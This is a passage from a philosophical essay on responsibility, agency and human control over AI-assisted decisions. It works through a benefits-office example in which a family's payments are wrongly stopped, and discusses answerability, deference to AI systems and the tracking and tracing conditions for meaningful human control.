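To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when a person fails to act on it. If someone had reason to take his children to the beach today and didn't, he has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver was obliged to guard against running anyone over. He took the precautions this required, but a child still died. For Kiener, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing the driver can do. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases rather than as a proof.

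The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect how the driver weighed his reasons. One could defend Shoemaker by saying that the driver ought to speak to the parents out of decency, even though he isn't responsible for the death, just as a passer-by who saw the accident might owe them a description of it. Kiener replies that an eyewitness only reports what happened, whereas the driver has to account for what he did. This difference seems real, but it is less clear that it should be called "responsibility".

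Strict answerability is easy to find in the benefits office. Suppose the caseworker who may refuse reads the kitchen fire file carefully and approves the stop, but the post room has put the insurer's letter in another family's file. She isn't to blame, but the family can still ask her why she approved it, and she can tell them what she read and what was missing. The caseworker who clicks without judging also owes them an answer, but she will have to say that she didn't look, which gives them grounds to blame her.

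So strict answerability determines who has to explain, but leaves open who is at fault. Kiener distinguishes it from strict liability in law, under which evidence of care makes no difference. Someone who is only strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that she took care. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, also draws on criminal cases in which the burden of proof shifts to the accused. A similar shift would help the family, who can't know what happened inside the office and would otherwise have to prove that someone was careless.

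Kiener expects many people to be answerable when AI is involved in an accident. Engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users may each contribute to the accident, and each has some obligation to guard against it. He doesn't think that sharing responsibility with more people reduces any one person's share. How much a person contributed may affect how strong her duty to answer is, but a small contribution doesn't remove it.

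Kiener's distinction between actual and backup causes gives awkward results for reviewers. When either of two causes could have produced a harm but only one did, he holds the person behind the actual cause answerable, not the person behind the backup. Suppose the caseworker may not refuse to stop a payment, and the system will stop it at midnight if she hasn't clicked by then. She clicks at noon, so her click causes the stop and the midnight rule is an unused backup. She then seems to be answerable while the person who wrote the rule isn't, which looks like a moral crumple zone. Kiener could reply that the rule's author also contributed by giving her no real choice, and that people can be answerable for keeping a harmful backup in place. Even if she is answerable, she owes only an account, and she has a good one, since she read the file, objected and could not have prevented the stop.

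Kiener admits that having many answerable people is a problem too. If there are dozens, holding them all to account is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. He responds less fully to the worry that the family might receive six careful explanations, all from people who did their best, and still feel that something is missing. He challenges his critics to say why anyone would need blame once such a system of answering worked well, and he allows for blame if the answers reveal a fault. But the family may be asking in order to find out whether there was a fault, so the system would also need a way to check the answers.

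### What a signature can do

People often say that a reviewer "takes responsibility" for a decision. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the phrase for an attitude. A person takes responsibility when she sees that her choices affect the world and accepts that she is a fair target of others' reactions, such as gratitude and resentment. She must also have good evidence for this view of herself.

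Fischer and Ravizza hold that people take responsibility for ways of acting, not for each act separately, so the caseworker probably can't escape responsibility by thinking of herself as part of the machine. She presumably accepts that others may complain about things she does out of habit, such as leaving a door unlocked. If so, she has already accepted responsibility for clicking out of habit, even if she feels that the system decided. The demand for evidence protects a caseworker who isn't allowed to refuse. She may feel guilty about every stop, but she couldn't have prevented them, so her guilt doesn't make her responsible.

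David Enoch and Kiener argue that a person can make herself responsible by declaring that she is, just as she can create an obligation by making a promise. Enoch thinks that Williams's lorry driver isn't responsible just after the accident but can, and should, take responsibility. The obvious objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that the driver was strictly answerable all along. Taking responsibility allows others to hold a person to account without treating her unfairly, which is useful when many people are answerable and choosing among them would be arbitrary.

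A signature could in principle be a declaration of this kind, but a caseworker who clicks "approve" 100 times a day isn't volunteering to take responsibility. If she signs because she would otherwise lose her job, it is doubtful that she has given anyone permission to single her out. Even if she did volunteer, she would be, in Kiener's terms, fully but not solely responsible, so her manager would still have to answer for the workload.

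Suppose that the caseworker may not refuse and the office asks her to sign a statement under each stop. What the signature changes depends on what the statement says:

- **"I approved this stop."** This records what happened and leaves her moral position as it was.
- **"I have read the file and agree with the stop."** If this is false, she has done something wrong by signing it, and the family can blame her for misleading them. If the office made her sign, they can blame the office too.
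- **"I will answer the family's questions about this stop."** This works much like a promise. It gives her a duty she may not have had before, and she can keep it even though she had no control over the stop.
- **"I accept the blame if this stop is wrong."** This fails. Blame is a response to a fault, and she can't acquire a fault by announcing that she has one.

A signature can create duties, and a false one can be a new wrong, but it can't make up for control the reviewer never had. If she signs on Monday that she will check every stop this week, and the office gives her the time and power to do so, she will be at fault on Friday for the files she didn't open. If the office doesn't give her the time and power, it has only obtained a promise she can't keep.

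### Does explaining a system make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues write in their introduction that making a system with a human in the loop easier to interpret and explain makes it harder to attribute responsibility clearly, and vice versa. They call this conflict unavoidable.

Chiodo and colleagues start from the theory of computation, where an oracle is an outside source that a program can consult for answers it doesn't work out itself. They treat the human as the oracle and sort systems by how they consult her. In "trivial monitoring", she can only stop the process or let it run. In "endpoint action", the system does its work and then consults her once, on a question whose answer can change the result. In "involved interaction", it consults her repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance.

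An involved benefits system might ask the caseworker whether the £2,400 was regular income, then who lives at the address, then whether an exception applies, choosing each question based on her earlier answers. Chiodo and colleagues prefer such systems for safety, because she has more influence and more chances to notice a mistake. But her answers change what the system does next, and its questions change how she sees the case. If the benefit is wrongly stopped, they argue, it may be impossible to tell what her answers contributed, even with a complete log. Her part would be easy to identify if she had only made the final choice.

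This argument doesn't support the claim in Chiodo and colleagues' introduction. In the involved system, her influence increases, but her part in the decision becomes harder to explain and responsibility becomes harder to assign. Since both get worse, they aren't in conflict. Chiodo and colleagues do say that frequent questions make the system's intermediate steps more visible to her, so one could restate the conflict by saying that working more closely with a system helps a person follow it but makes it harder for others to separate her contribution from the system's.

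That version is more plausible, but "unavoidable" is still too strong. Chiodo and colleagues equate being able to explain what happened with being able to predict it. Nobody can predict a game of chess from its first move, but a good player can find the blunder afterwards from the record. The office could do something similar by changing one of the caseworker's answers and running the system again. One difficulty is that the new answer may lead to questions nobody asked her, so someone would have to guess what she would have said. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, but one or two reruns might be enough to explain a particular mistake.

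Moral responsibility doesn't depend on the exact share of the outcome a person caused. If the log shows that the caseworker answered "yes, regular income" without opening the insurer's letter, the family has a complaint against her, whether her answer accounts for a tenth of the outcome or nine-tenths. But blame that is easy to assign may still be unfair. A moral crumple zone begins when a person acts only at the end and the office finds her name at once. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this danger and oppose holding the reviewer solely liable in any of their three set-ups, unless she was deliberately malicious or seriously negligent.

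Where the causes really can't be separated, they suggest that courts might learn from English cases about asbestos. Workers exposed by several employers developed a deadly cancer, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held that each employer that had materially increased the risk was liable in proportion to the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure would pay 30 per cent of the damages. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for that disease, making each such employer liable for the whole amount. Courts could use either rule to compensate a family harmed by an AI-assisted decision, but neither would show who deserved blame.

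Explanations do affect responsibility in another way, by changing what a reviewer can say she didn't know. If the caseworker's screen had shown "single payment from an insurer", she would have less excuse for approving the stop. If it had shown "monthly wages", she would have more excuse, because the system had misled her. But if the office attached a 30-page explanation to every recommendation, she would need an hour to read each one at two minutes a page, but she has only 4.8 minutes for the whole case. The office could then tell the family that she had all the information in front of her, although she had no time to read it.

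## Is agency preserved when someone approves what they do not understand?

Approval, understanding and responsibility can occur in almost any combination. The table describes six people connected with the stop in the kitchen fire case.

| Person | Approved the stop? | Understood the case? | Morally responsible for the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temp on his first day, whose manager told him that a second team checks every file | Yes | No | No |
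| The caseworker who clicks without judging | Yes | No | Yes |
| The caseworker who may not refuse | Yes, but only in form | Yes | No |
| A caseworker who sees the mistake, may refuse and approves anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A team leader on holiday, whose name appears on every letter | No | No | No, but the family blames her |
| The manager who told the supplier to count every large deposit as monthly income | No | Yes, as a kind of case | Yes |

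The temp is the clearest case of approval alone. He had no way of knowing that there was no second team. The caseworker who clicks without judging had the time and a reason to open some of the files, so her ignorance doesn't excuse her. The manager never saw the family's file. But he knew his instruction would catch insurance payouts and decided that separating them from wages would cost too much, so he understands very well why stops like this one are wrong.

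These cases settle most questions about whether approval, understanding and responsibility entail one another. The temp approves without understanding or being responsible, so approval entails neither. The manager understands the case and is responsible for the stop although he didn't approve it, so neither understanding nor responsibility entails approval. The caseworker who isn't allowed to refuse approves the stop and understands it, but she isn't responsible for it because she couldn't prevent it.

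Accounts of responsibility differ on whether it requires understanding. Sterz and colleagues' definition requires sufficient knowledge, Devitt allows blame for ignorance that a person brought on herself, and Kiener's strict answerability requires neither knowledge nor fault. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) asks three questions about a decision: who is to blame for it, who can justify it, and whose decision it was. Someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly, so blame doesn't require understanding. But Zeiser thinks a decision is fully a person's own only if that person understands and endorses the values behind the recommendation, so someone can be to blame for a decision that was only partly her own.

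Someone who approves a recommendation exercises agency if the decision is their own. At least four accounts explain what makes it their own, and they disagree about whether it is when the person doesn't understand what they approved.

### Standing behind a decision

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described drug addicts who can't resist their craving. One hates the craving and wishes that something else moved him. Another is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he can't stop, because he wants the craving to move him.

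On this view, a decision is a person's own if she stands behind it, and she can stand behind a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. So she can approve what she doesn't understand and still exercise her agency.

By this argument, a caseworker who may not refuse still makes her own decision when she agrees with a particular stop, although she couldn't have prevented it. It is harder to say this of a caseworker who clicks without judging, because a click isn't an endorsement. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it. A caseworker who neither supports nor opposes any of her 100 approvals is a little like that while she is at work.

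The main objection is that whoever words the options can determine which decision a person endorses. If the screen describes the kitchen fire case as "£2,400 received, income above limit", the caseworker may wholeheartedly approve the stop. If it says "£2,400 received from insurer after fire", she may reject the stop just as wholeheartedly. Frankfurt can't easily discount an endorsement produced this way, because he held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with her motives.

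He had a good reason for this. Everyone's attitudes come from somewhere, such as parents, colleagues or advertisements, and if outside influence disqualified an attitude, nobody would have any of their own. But influences can be treated differently. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test, which is roughly whether a person would have resisted an attitude if she had seen how it was forming. The caseworker would probably object if she learned that the screen had left out the insurer, but she wouldn't object to learning that a good trainer had taught her to look for insurers' letters. Endorsement can still matter under this test, but the test depends on what she would think if she understood more.

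Zeiser also ties endorsement to understanding. He describes Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse workforce. She uses an AI tool to rank applicants, but can't see how it weighs experience against education or takes account of diversity. If she follows the ranking, the choice is less her own than if she had understood and endorsed those weights. Zeiser thinks this is true even if the weights happen to match her values. This loss is separate from the risk of error, since the shortlist may be excellent. He suggests showing her the tool's values so that she can accept or reject them, or letting her adjust them.

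Zeiser's worry fits a recruiter better than a benefits office. Susan's employer presumably wants her judgement about people, but a family's entitlement shouldn't depend on whether a lenient or a strict official handles the case. If the rules determine the answer, nothing is lost when the decision doesn't express the caseworker's character. The worry still applies in full when the rules leave her discretion, for example over an emergency grant.

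### Knowing what one has authorised

Medical ethics has long dealt with people who sign things they don't understand. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In the first, a patient intentionally authorises a procedure, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others. In the second, she satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system, usually by signing a form after the required disclosure.

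Understanding a medical procedure and giving legally valid consent to it don't always go together. A frightened patient may sign a valid consent form without understanding it. A mature 15-year-old may understand an operation and agree to it, even though the law in her country gives her agreement no effect.

In the benefits office, every click is valid under the rules. Neither the caseworker who clicks without judging nor the one who may not refuse gives an autonomous authorisation, but for different reasons. One lacks understanding, and the other is under the office's control. Faden and Beauchamp's definition therefore keeps apart the two failures that a single notion of "control" runs together. As an argument about agency, it goes like this:

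1. An approval is an exercise of the approver's agency only if she authorises the decision, and doesn't merely trigger it.
2. Nobody can authorise a decision without substantially understanding what it is.
3. So someone who approves a decision without that understanding has triggered it but hasn't exercised her agency over it.

The word "substantially" is the weak point, because it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. If the standard is high, many everyday decisions would not count as authorised, since people take out mortgages and swallow tablets that they couldn't explain. If it is low, even the caseworker who clicks without judging may meet it. She knows more about her decision than some patients know about their operations, because she knows that her click will stop a household's payments and that the household can appeal.

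The best defence is that the standard depends on what the approval is for. A surgeon has already judged that the operation suits the patient. The patient's consent adds her permission, and for that she mainly needs to know what will happen to her, the risks and the alternatives. The office asks the caseworker to judge whether the recommendation is right, so she needs to understand enough to do that, including whether the £2,400 was income. Knowing what the button does would be enough only if someone else had already made that judgement. Whether an AI system can fill that role is a question about deference.

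### Being able to give the reasons

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines someone who has to decide whether to adopt an animal she can't see. She will take it home to her family if it is a dog, but she shouldn't if it is a wolf. Her only information is an AI system's estimate, from a photograph, of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but she doesn't know that all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and that it identifies wolves by the snow in the background.

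Babushkina contrasts two ways of taking such a decision seriously. The adopter may ask who will be to blame if the animal turns out to be a wolf, and be ready to accept the blame herself. Or she may ask how to avoid bringing home a wolf. Someone can be prepared to take the blame and still do nothing to prevent the harm. Babushkina therefore separates responsibility for a decision, which concerns its results, from responsibility in making it, which concerns how a person deliberates while she can still choose. Responsibility in making the decision includes a duty to evaluate the system's output as a reason for action.

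The duty follows from what it takes to justify a decision. The adopter has to say why she believed the animal was a dog and, if she believed it because of the system, why the system's output was a good reason to believe it. If she can't, Babushkina concludes, she doesn't yet have enough information to choose either way. The caseworker who clicks without judging lacks that information for every file.

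Babushkina writes about responsibility, but her argument also suggests an account of agency. On this account, a decision must have an author who can give the reasons for it as her own, so someone who can only report a recommendation is not the author of the resulting decision.

Her conclusion about AI systems is too strong. She holds that a true belief based on such a system's output is true largely by luck, and that nobody should use these systems for decisions without another way of checking the truth. The adopter's problem is that the system's success rate came from one kind of picture. If the animal shelter had tested it on several thousand photographs of its own animals, taken in all seasons, the adopter would have a good reason to rely on it, just as she can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. She could then give an account of her decision based on the tests rather than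 on ears and snouts.

Walton (2026) sets a stricter requirement in *The Decision No One Authored*, an unpublished manuscript not yet reviewed by a journal. Walton's example is a recruiter who uses an AI ranking of applicants. She can override it, the firm can name her as the person who signed, and she would defend the ranking if anyone asked. But the tool ranks people by how likely they are to become a "high performer", a label the tool's makers derived from the firm's old records. Walton thinks the recruiter has control over the decision but that it has no author, because nobody ever decided that this was the right standard for the job.

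According to Walton, a decision has an author only if someone answerable has exercised judgement over its purpose, the standards for a good result, the checking of the result, its acceptance, and the final form in which it goes out. The purpose and standards can be settled once, by people far from the case, but the other three steps must be repeated for each decision. A doctor who uses AI to draft her notes can meet all five conditions. Her profession set the standards, she adopted them when she joined it, and she checks each draft against what happened in the consultation before she signs it.

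The distinction between adopting a standard and merely buying a product that contains one applies to the benefits office. A legislature wrote the rule that compensation isn't income, and the caseworker accepted that rule when she took the job. But suppose the supplier's programmers had counted every large deposit as monthly income because that was easiest to code, and nobody in the office had noticed. The caseworker could then apply a rule that nobody with any authority had chosen, even on days when she reads the files.

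Walton criticises Zeiser for requiring only that the decision-maker be able to endorse the tool's values. Walton says someone can be ready to defend a standard on request without ever having chosen it. The disagreement seems smaller than this criticism suggests, because Zeiser asks for real insight into the tool's values, and a person who examines a standard and then accepts it has done much of what Walton means by adopting it.

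A harder problem for any account of this kind is that people can give reasons that played no part in their decisions. A caseworker who approved a stop without thinking may read the system's explanation afterwards and repeat it fluently to the family. A colleague who is good at noticing unfairness, of the sort Sliwa describes, may decide well but explain badly. If authorship consisted in explaining well, the caseworker would count as the author of her decision and the colleague would not. A defender of the view should therefore require that the reasons made a difference to the decision. The caseworker would have approved the stop whether the £2,400 was wages or compensation, so neither fact was her reason.

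### Trusting for good reasons

People often follow a doctor's or a lawyer's advice without understanding it, and we don't usually think they have stopped making their own decisions. Choosing whom to trust, on what subject and for how long takes judgement, which a person can exercise well without understanding the advice itself. If so, she can approve what she doesn't understand and remain an agent.

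*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines when such trust in an AI system is rational. It starts from preemptionism, a strict view that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities. On this view, if an authority is reliably better than you at finding the truth, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because adding your weaker judgement would only make you less accurate. The caseworker who overrode a better system made the office less accurate in this way.

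Lange rejects this view for AI systems. A system may have missed something that the user knows, and its strong record can make her assume that it has already taken this into account. Hesitation, contradictions and breaches of their field's standards help others to notice when human experts are unreliable, but AI systems often give no such signs. A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is also left with no reasons about the patient.

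He proposes that a user treat the output of a proven system as a strong reason alongside her own. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her trust in four situations, to which the benefits office supplies examples:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system. The supplier tested it on employees, and this file belongs to a self-employed plumber.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. Several families have recently won appeals about insurance money.
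- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. A colleague who specialises in compensation thinks the stop is wrong.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system probably didn't consider. The insurer's letter is in the file as a scanned image that the system can't read.

Under this rule, the caseworker must know enough about the system to notice the first two problems, and enough about the case to notice the letter, but she doesn't have to understand why the system recommends a stop. The caseworker who clicks without judging may say that she trusts the system, but reasoned deference doesn't excuse her, because she does nothing that could lead her to stop trusting it.

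A good overall record is not enough either, because the system may still do no better than chance on files with a single large deposit. If two files in 100 are of that kind, a caseworker who handles 100 files a day would need 25 working days to judge the system on 50 of them, and she would have to find out the right answer for each one.

Lange's proposal contains some tension. He says that the output should join the user's reasons rather than replace them, but if none of the four situations arises, the user defers, just as a preemptionist would. She differs from the preemptionist in what she watches for. Lange also expects few current systems to qualify for this kind of trust. The closest are specialised tools, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical tests and give doctors a way to question odd results.

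Lange writes about what it is rational to believe, so the step from rational trust to agency needs its own defence. Walton's manuscript contains the strongest objection to that step. A recruiter who says that she has thought about it and trusts the system can answer for her trust, but she still can't say why "high performer" is the right standard. The comparison with doctors and lawyers strengthens the objection. A patient who doesn't understand a treatment relies on a doctor who does and who can answer for it, but when a caseworker relies on a system, possibly nobody has judged the case. The system's testers can answer for its accuracy, but they can't tell the family why they lost their money.

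This reply narrows the argument but does not refute it. The caseworker who defers for good reasons makes her own decision to rely on the system for files like this one. It is much less clear whether the stop is also her decision.

### Why deference seems worse on moral questions

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish deferring to an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. In their examples, it is sensible to believe a physicist who says that matter has more than four phases, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. A friend who reminds you that your ride to work is five flat miles can talk you out of buying an expensive mountain bike, even if she knows little about bicycles, because you can see for yourself that she is right. When you weigh the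 reasons yourself, it matters much less whether the adviser is reliable or even cares about the truth.

Landes and colleagues list several of philosophers' objections to moral deference: it holds back a person's moral growth and her contribution to the moral community, it is inauthentic, and a virtuous person wouldn't do it. These objections all concern the person who defers, so they matter little to a family that is about to lose its rent money and cares more about the right result than about the caseworker's moral growth. A caseworker who knows she is prejudiced against certain households may even have a moral duty to defer to someone else's judgement about them.

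A more important difference here between moral and factual questions is that it is hard to see what a moral adviser's track record would be, and reasoned deference depends on such a record. A bank statement can show that the system was wrong about a payment, but no document shows that it was wrong about how much hardship an office may risk to save public money.

A recommendation to stop a family's payment involves both a factual and a moral judgement. Whether the family is probably entitled to the money is largely a factual question. How sure the office should be before it stops the payment is partly a moral one, because it depends on how much worse it is to stop a payment wrongly than to continue one wrongly. If the system displays a 72 per cent chance that the family isn't entitled, the caseworker has to make that comparison herself. If it displays only "stop", somebody has already made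 the comparison, and by deferring she accepts a moral view that she may never have seen.

So a caseworker could reasonably defer to the system on the probability, and either decide the moral question herself or follow a rule that the legislature has made openly. The two questions can never be separated perfectly. Zeiser points out that even a system that only supplies information can weaken a person's ownership of a decision. For example, labelling the £2,400 "income" determines how the rules apply, even though the label looks like a fact.

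Landes and colleagues also ran three experiments on how people respond to moral advice from language models, using everyday dilemmas in which participants had to choose between helping others and suiting themselves. In one, they attributed the same AI-generated advice to either a language model or a human philosopher. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the supposed source didn't affect how much the advice changed their answers. In another, a language model first gave participants either appropriate advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. This didn't affect how persuasive its later advice was. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

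Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer answer by answer, accepting advice that seems good enough. If so, they do the opposite of what Lange recommends, because someone who defers rationally should care a great deal about the adviser's record. But a bare recommendation may instead have prompted participants to supply their own reasons, since anyone can think of reasons for and against taking the last slice of pizza. That would explain why the stated reasons added nothing. It would also make the results less worrying for small dilemmas than for a benefits file, where the caseworker can't supply the missing facts.

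### One case or the policy

Suppose an experienced caseworker studies the system's test results and the appeals families have won. She decides to approve recommendations without further checks when a family's only income is a regular wage, and to read every file that contains a single large deposit. The office allows this. She then approves 60 wage files in half an hour without understanding any of them.

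Her approvals look just like those of the caseworker who clicks without judging, but they carry out a policy that she chose for good reasons and can change, so it would be strange to say that she has no agency. Her agency over each of the 60 cases, however, comes only from that policy. If a household asks why its payments stopped, she can explain why she relies on the system for wage files, but that doesn't answer the household's question.

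Few reviewers choose the policy themselves. More often a manager decides that staff will rely on the system, and sets the number of files so high that they have little choice. The manager then has agency over the policy, and the caseworker may have none over either the policy or the case. Someone can also be in the reverse position. A caseworker may judge each file with great care and have no say in whether the office uses the system at all. (Whether policies set in advance can give people enough control is a separate question from whose decisions they are.)

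Someone also has to judge whether a policy applies to a particular case. Walton argues that even if a supplier had thought carefully about the label "high performer", someone would still have to decide whether it suited this firm and this job. The experienced caseworker has the same task. If a "regular wage" turns out to be six monthly instalments of an insurance payout, her policy gives the wrong result, and she will find out only if she sometimes checks individual cases.

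Looking at cases also helps people improve policies. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people who have to apply a law to particular individuals keep asking whether the law is the right one. A caseworker who has told several families that a grandparent's gift for school shoes counts as income may begin to doubt the rule. If the office handed all such cases to the system, the rule might last longer because no official had to defend it to anyone. So agency over the policy depends partly on someone continuing to exercise agency over cases.

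### Deciding for oneself and for others

A patient may tell her doctor that she doesn't want to hear the details and will do whatever he thinks best. Many people would accept this as her own decision, although she has chosen not to understand the treatment. It is her body, she will live with the result, and the requirement to inform her exists mainly for her benefit, so she can waive it.

A caseworker can't do the same with a family's file, because if she tells her manager she would rather not know the details, she gives up a protection that belongs to the family. The comparison between approval and informed consent is therefore limited. The patient permits something that will happen to her, while the caseworker decides what will happen to other people, who may not even know she exists.

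Babushkina leaves open to whom a person owes the duty to evaluate an AI system's output. The person may owe it to anyone who depends on the decision, because they are vulnerable to it. The duty would then be weaker for someone who asks a system which film to watch than for the caseworker. Or the person may owe it to herself as a moral agent, which is how the British idealist F. H. Bradley thought of all moral duties. In that case, even the patient who leaves everything to her doctor may be failing in a duty, though nobody else could complain about it.

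Susienka's argument centres on what other people are owed. She writes mainly about judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular people. In her view, a defendant or a patient is entitled to "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as persons. When the stakes are high, this requires someone to make the judgement their own and to appreciate what it means for the defendant's or patient's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. An AI system can't do this, so something is missing even if the system reaches the same conclusion as a human expert.

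Susienka doubts that a human sign-off will usually provide it. Reviewers are under pressure to conform to the system and would rarely override it, and the procedure distances the official from the person affected. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should determine which.

Such a right could harm the people it is meant to protect. If a caseworker who is right in 90 per cent of cases replaced a system that is right in 98 per cent, 1,000 decisions would contain about 100 mistakes instead of 20. A family that wrongly lost its payments might not feel more respected just because a sympathetic official had made the mistake. But Susienka's argument allows the caseworker to use the system's recommendation as evidence, read the file and then make her own judgement. That would meet the demand for recognition if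 she had the time and the power to do it.

Susienka also objects that statistical judgements treat people as members of a kind, and claims that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. The second claim goes too far, because a caseworker should treat a 72 per cent chance differently from a 2 per cent chance. But the 72 per cent describes households that resemble this one in the respects the system has recorded. The system may not have recorded the insurer's letter, and the family can fairly demand that somebody consider it.

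Being owed recognition is different from being owed reasons. An official could fully appreciate how serious a decision is and still send a letter that explained nothing. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, which draws on philosophical work about explanation, argues that the usual grounds for a right to explanation call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. It recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

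For the benefits office, this difficulty matters less than it seems to. The family can appeal without knowing what happened inside the system, as long as it knows that the office counted the £2,400 as income, and under which rule. It can then send in the insurer's letter and point to the exception for compensation. Someone who understands the case can explain this to the family without knowing how the system works. A good record is no substitute for that explanation, because a family that learns only that the office is right 98 times in 100 has nothing to write in its appeal.

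## Can people keep control without approving each decision?

The experienced caseworker who approves 60 wage files in half an hour adds little with each click, because her policy already determines what she will do. The office could save her the half hour by letting the system act on those files by itself. Payments would then stop or continue without anyone's approval, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people would not necessarily have given up control over them. Control, on this account, depends on whether the system would act differently if the relevant human reasons were different, and whether somebody understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

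### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory about people's responsibility for their own actions. In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that led to the action, which they call its mechanism, be moderately responsive to reasons and be the person's own.

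A mechanism is responsive if a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and could act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help. He could help without serious risk and accepts that he should, but his phobia keeps him indoors. "Moderately" allows for ordinary weakness, since the person has to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but needs to act on them only in some.

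The test is how the mechanism would respond to different reasons, whether or not the person could have changed them. Suppose a caseworker stops a payment because the file shows undeclared wages. Her way of reading files is responsive to reasons if it would have led her to continue the payment had the money been compensation.

The second condition rules out cases such as brainwashing and hypnosis, in which a person's behaviour may respond to somebody else's reasons but not to their own. A mechanism becomes a person's own when they take responsibility for it, which includes accepting that others may fairly react to what they do through it. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. The caseworker who tosses a coin for each household has therefore made the coin part of how she decides, even though it doesn't respond to reasons.

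If a coin can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts, so can software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who think the mind extends into tools, and treat an autonomous system as part of that mechanism. They also rely on Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if ordinary causes fully explain what they do. If responsibility required a special human power to escape such causes, it might end as soon as a machine took over the decision.

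### Tracking: would the system act differently?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, replaces responsiveness to reasons. They take the word from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if her belief follows the facts. In their example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and leave to make coffee. When you return, Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer won. He then wins this year's match when it resumes. Your belief was true and you had good grounds, but you would have believed the same if he had lost.

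A system can be right in the same lucky way. Like the system in Babushkina's example of the unseen animal, a program that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe told wolves from huskies correctly only because it was detecting the snow behind the wolves. To track the difference between the animals, the program must do three things:

1. When it gets a picture of a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If it got a picture of a husky instead, in any of a wide range of settings, it would not answer "wolf".
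3. If it got a picture of a wolf in any of those settings, it would still answer "wolf".

Suppose a test contains 100 wolves in snow and 100 huskies on grass. A program that detects only snow gets all 200 right. If the testers put half the huskies in snow, the same program's accuracy falls to 75 per cent, and if they swap every background, it falls to zero. A high score is evidence of tracking only if the test varies the animal and the background separately.

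Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the facts and the human moral reasons that bear on a decision. A benefits system should recommend stopping the kitchen fire family's payments if the £2,400 is wages and continuing them if it is compensation. It should also change its recommendations if the legislature decides that compensation counts as income. A system that recommends stopping payments after every large deposit tracks neither the facts nor the reasons, even if it has a good record because most large deposits are wages.

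Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, and a system that works with probabilities can qualify. Someone has to decide how reliable the tracking must be for a given purpose. Designers can make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. A vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it has its own lane. The benefits office could ask insurers to label their payments, or it could keep files with a single large deposit away from the system.

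### Tracing: does anyone understand and answer for it?

The second condition, tracing, corresponds to the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Philosophers already use the idea to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if she was too incapacitated to control the car. Her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person.

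Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person at two times to many people and a machine. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of what it does. Suppose the supplier's programmers know that the system misreads single payments but assume that the office will catch the mistakes, while the manager accepts responsibility for the system but believes that it reads payments well. Together they have everything that tracing requires, but no single person does, so the office has a responsibility gap that naming the manager in a policy document wouldn't close.

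Aviation shows how responsibility can fall on different people. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from a collision, and in a split-second emergency the default is to let the system act. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that before the flight, a pilot must check, or have someone else check, that he will be able to do what he ought to do in the cockpit. If he neglects this and later finds that he can't, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed him, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make the check unduly difficult.

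Tracing is therefore meant to ensure that some people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent an accident, and it is also a way to find someone to blame if one happens.

### Control without a button

Neither condition requires an operator to approve each decision. A system can track the right reasons, and someone can understand it and take responsibility for it, even when nobody reviews the case it is acting on.

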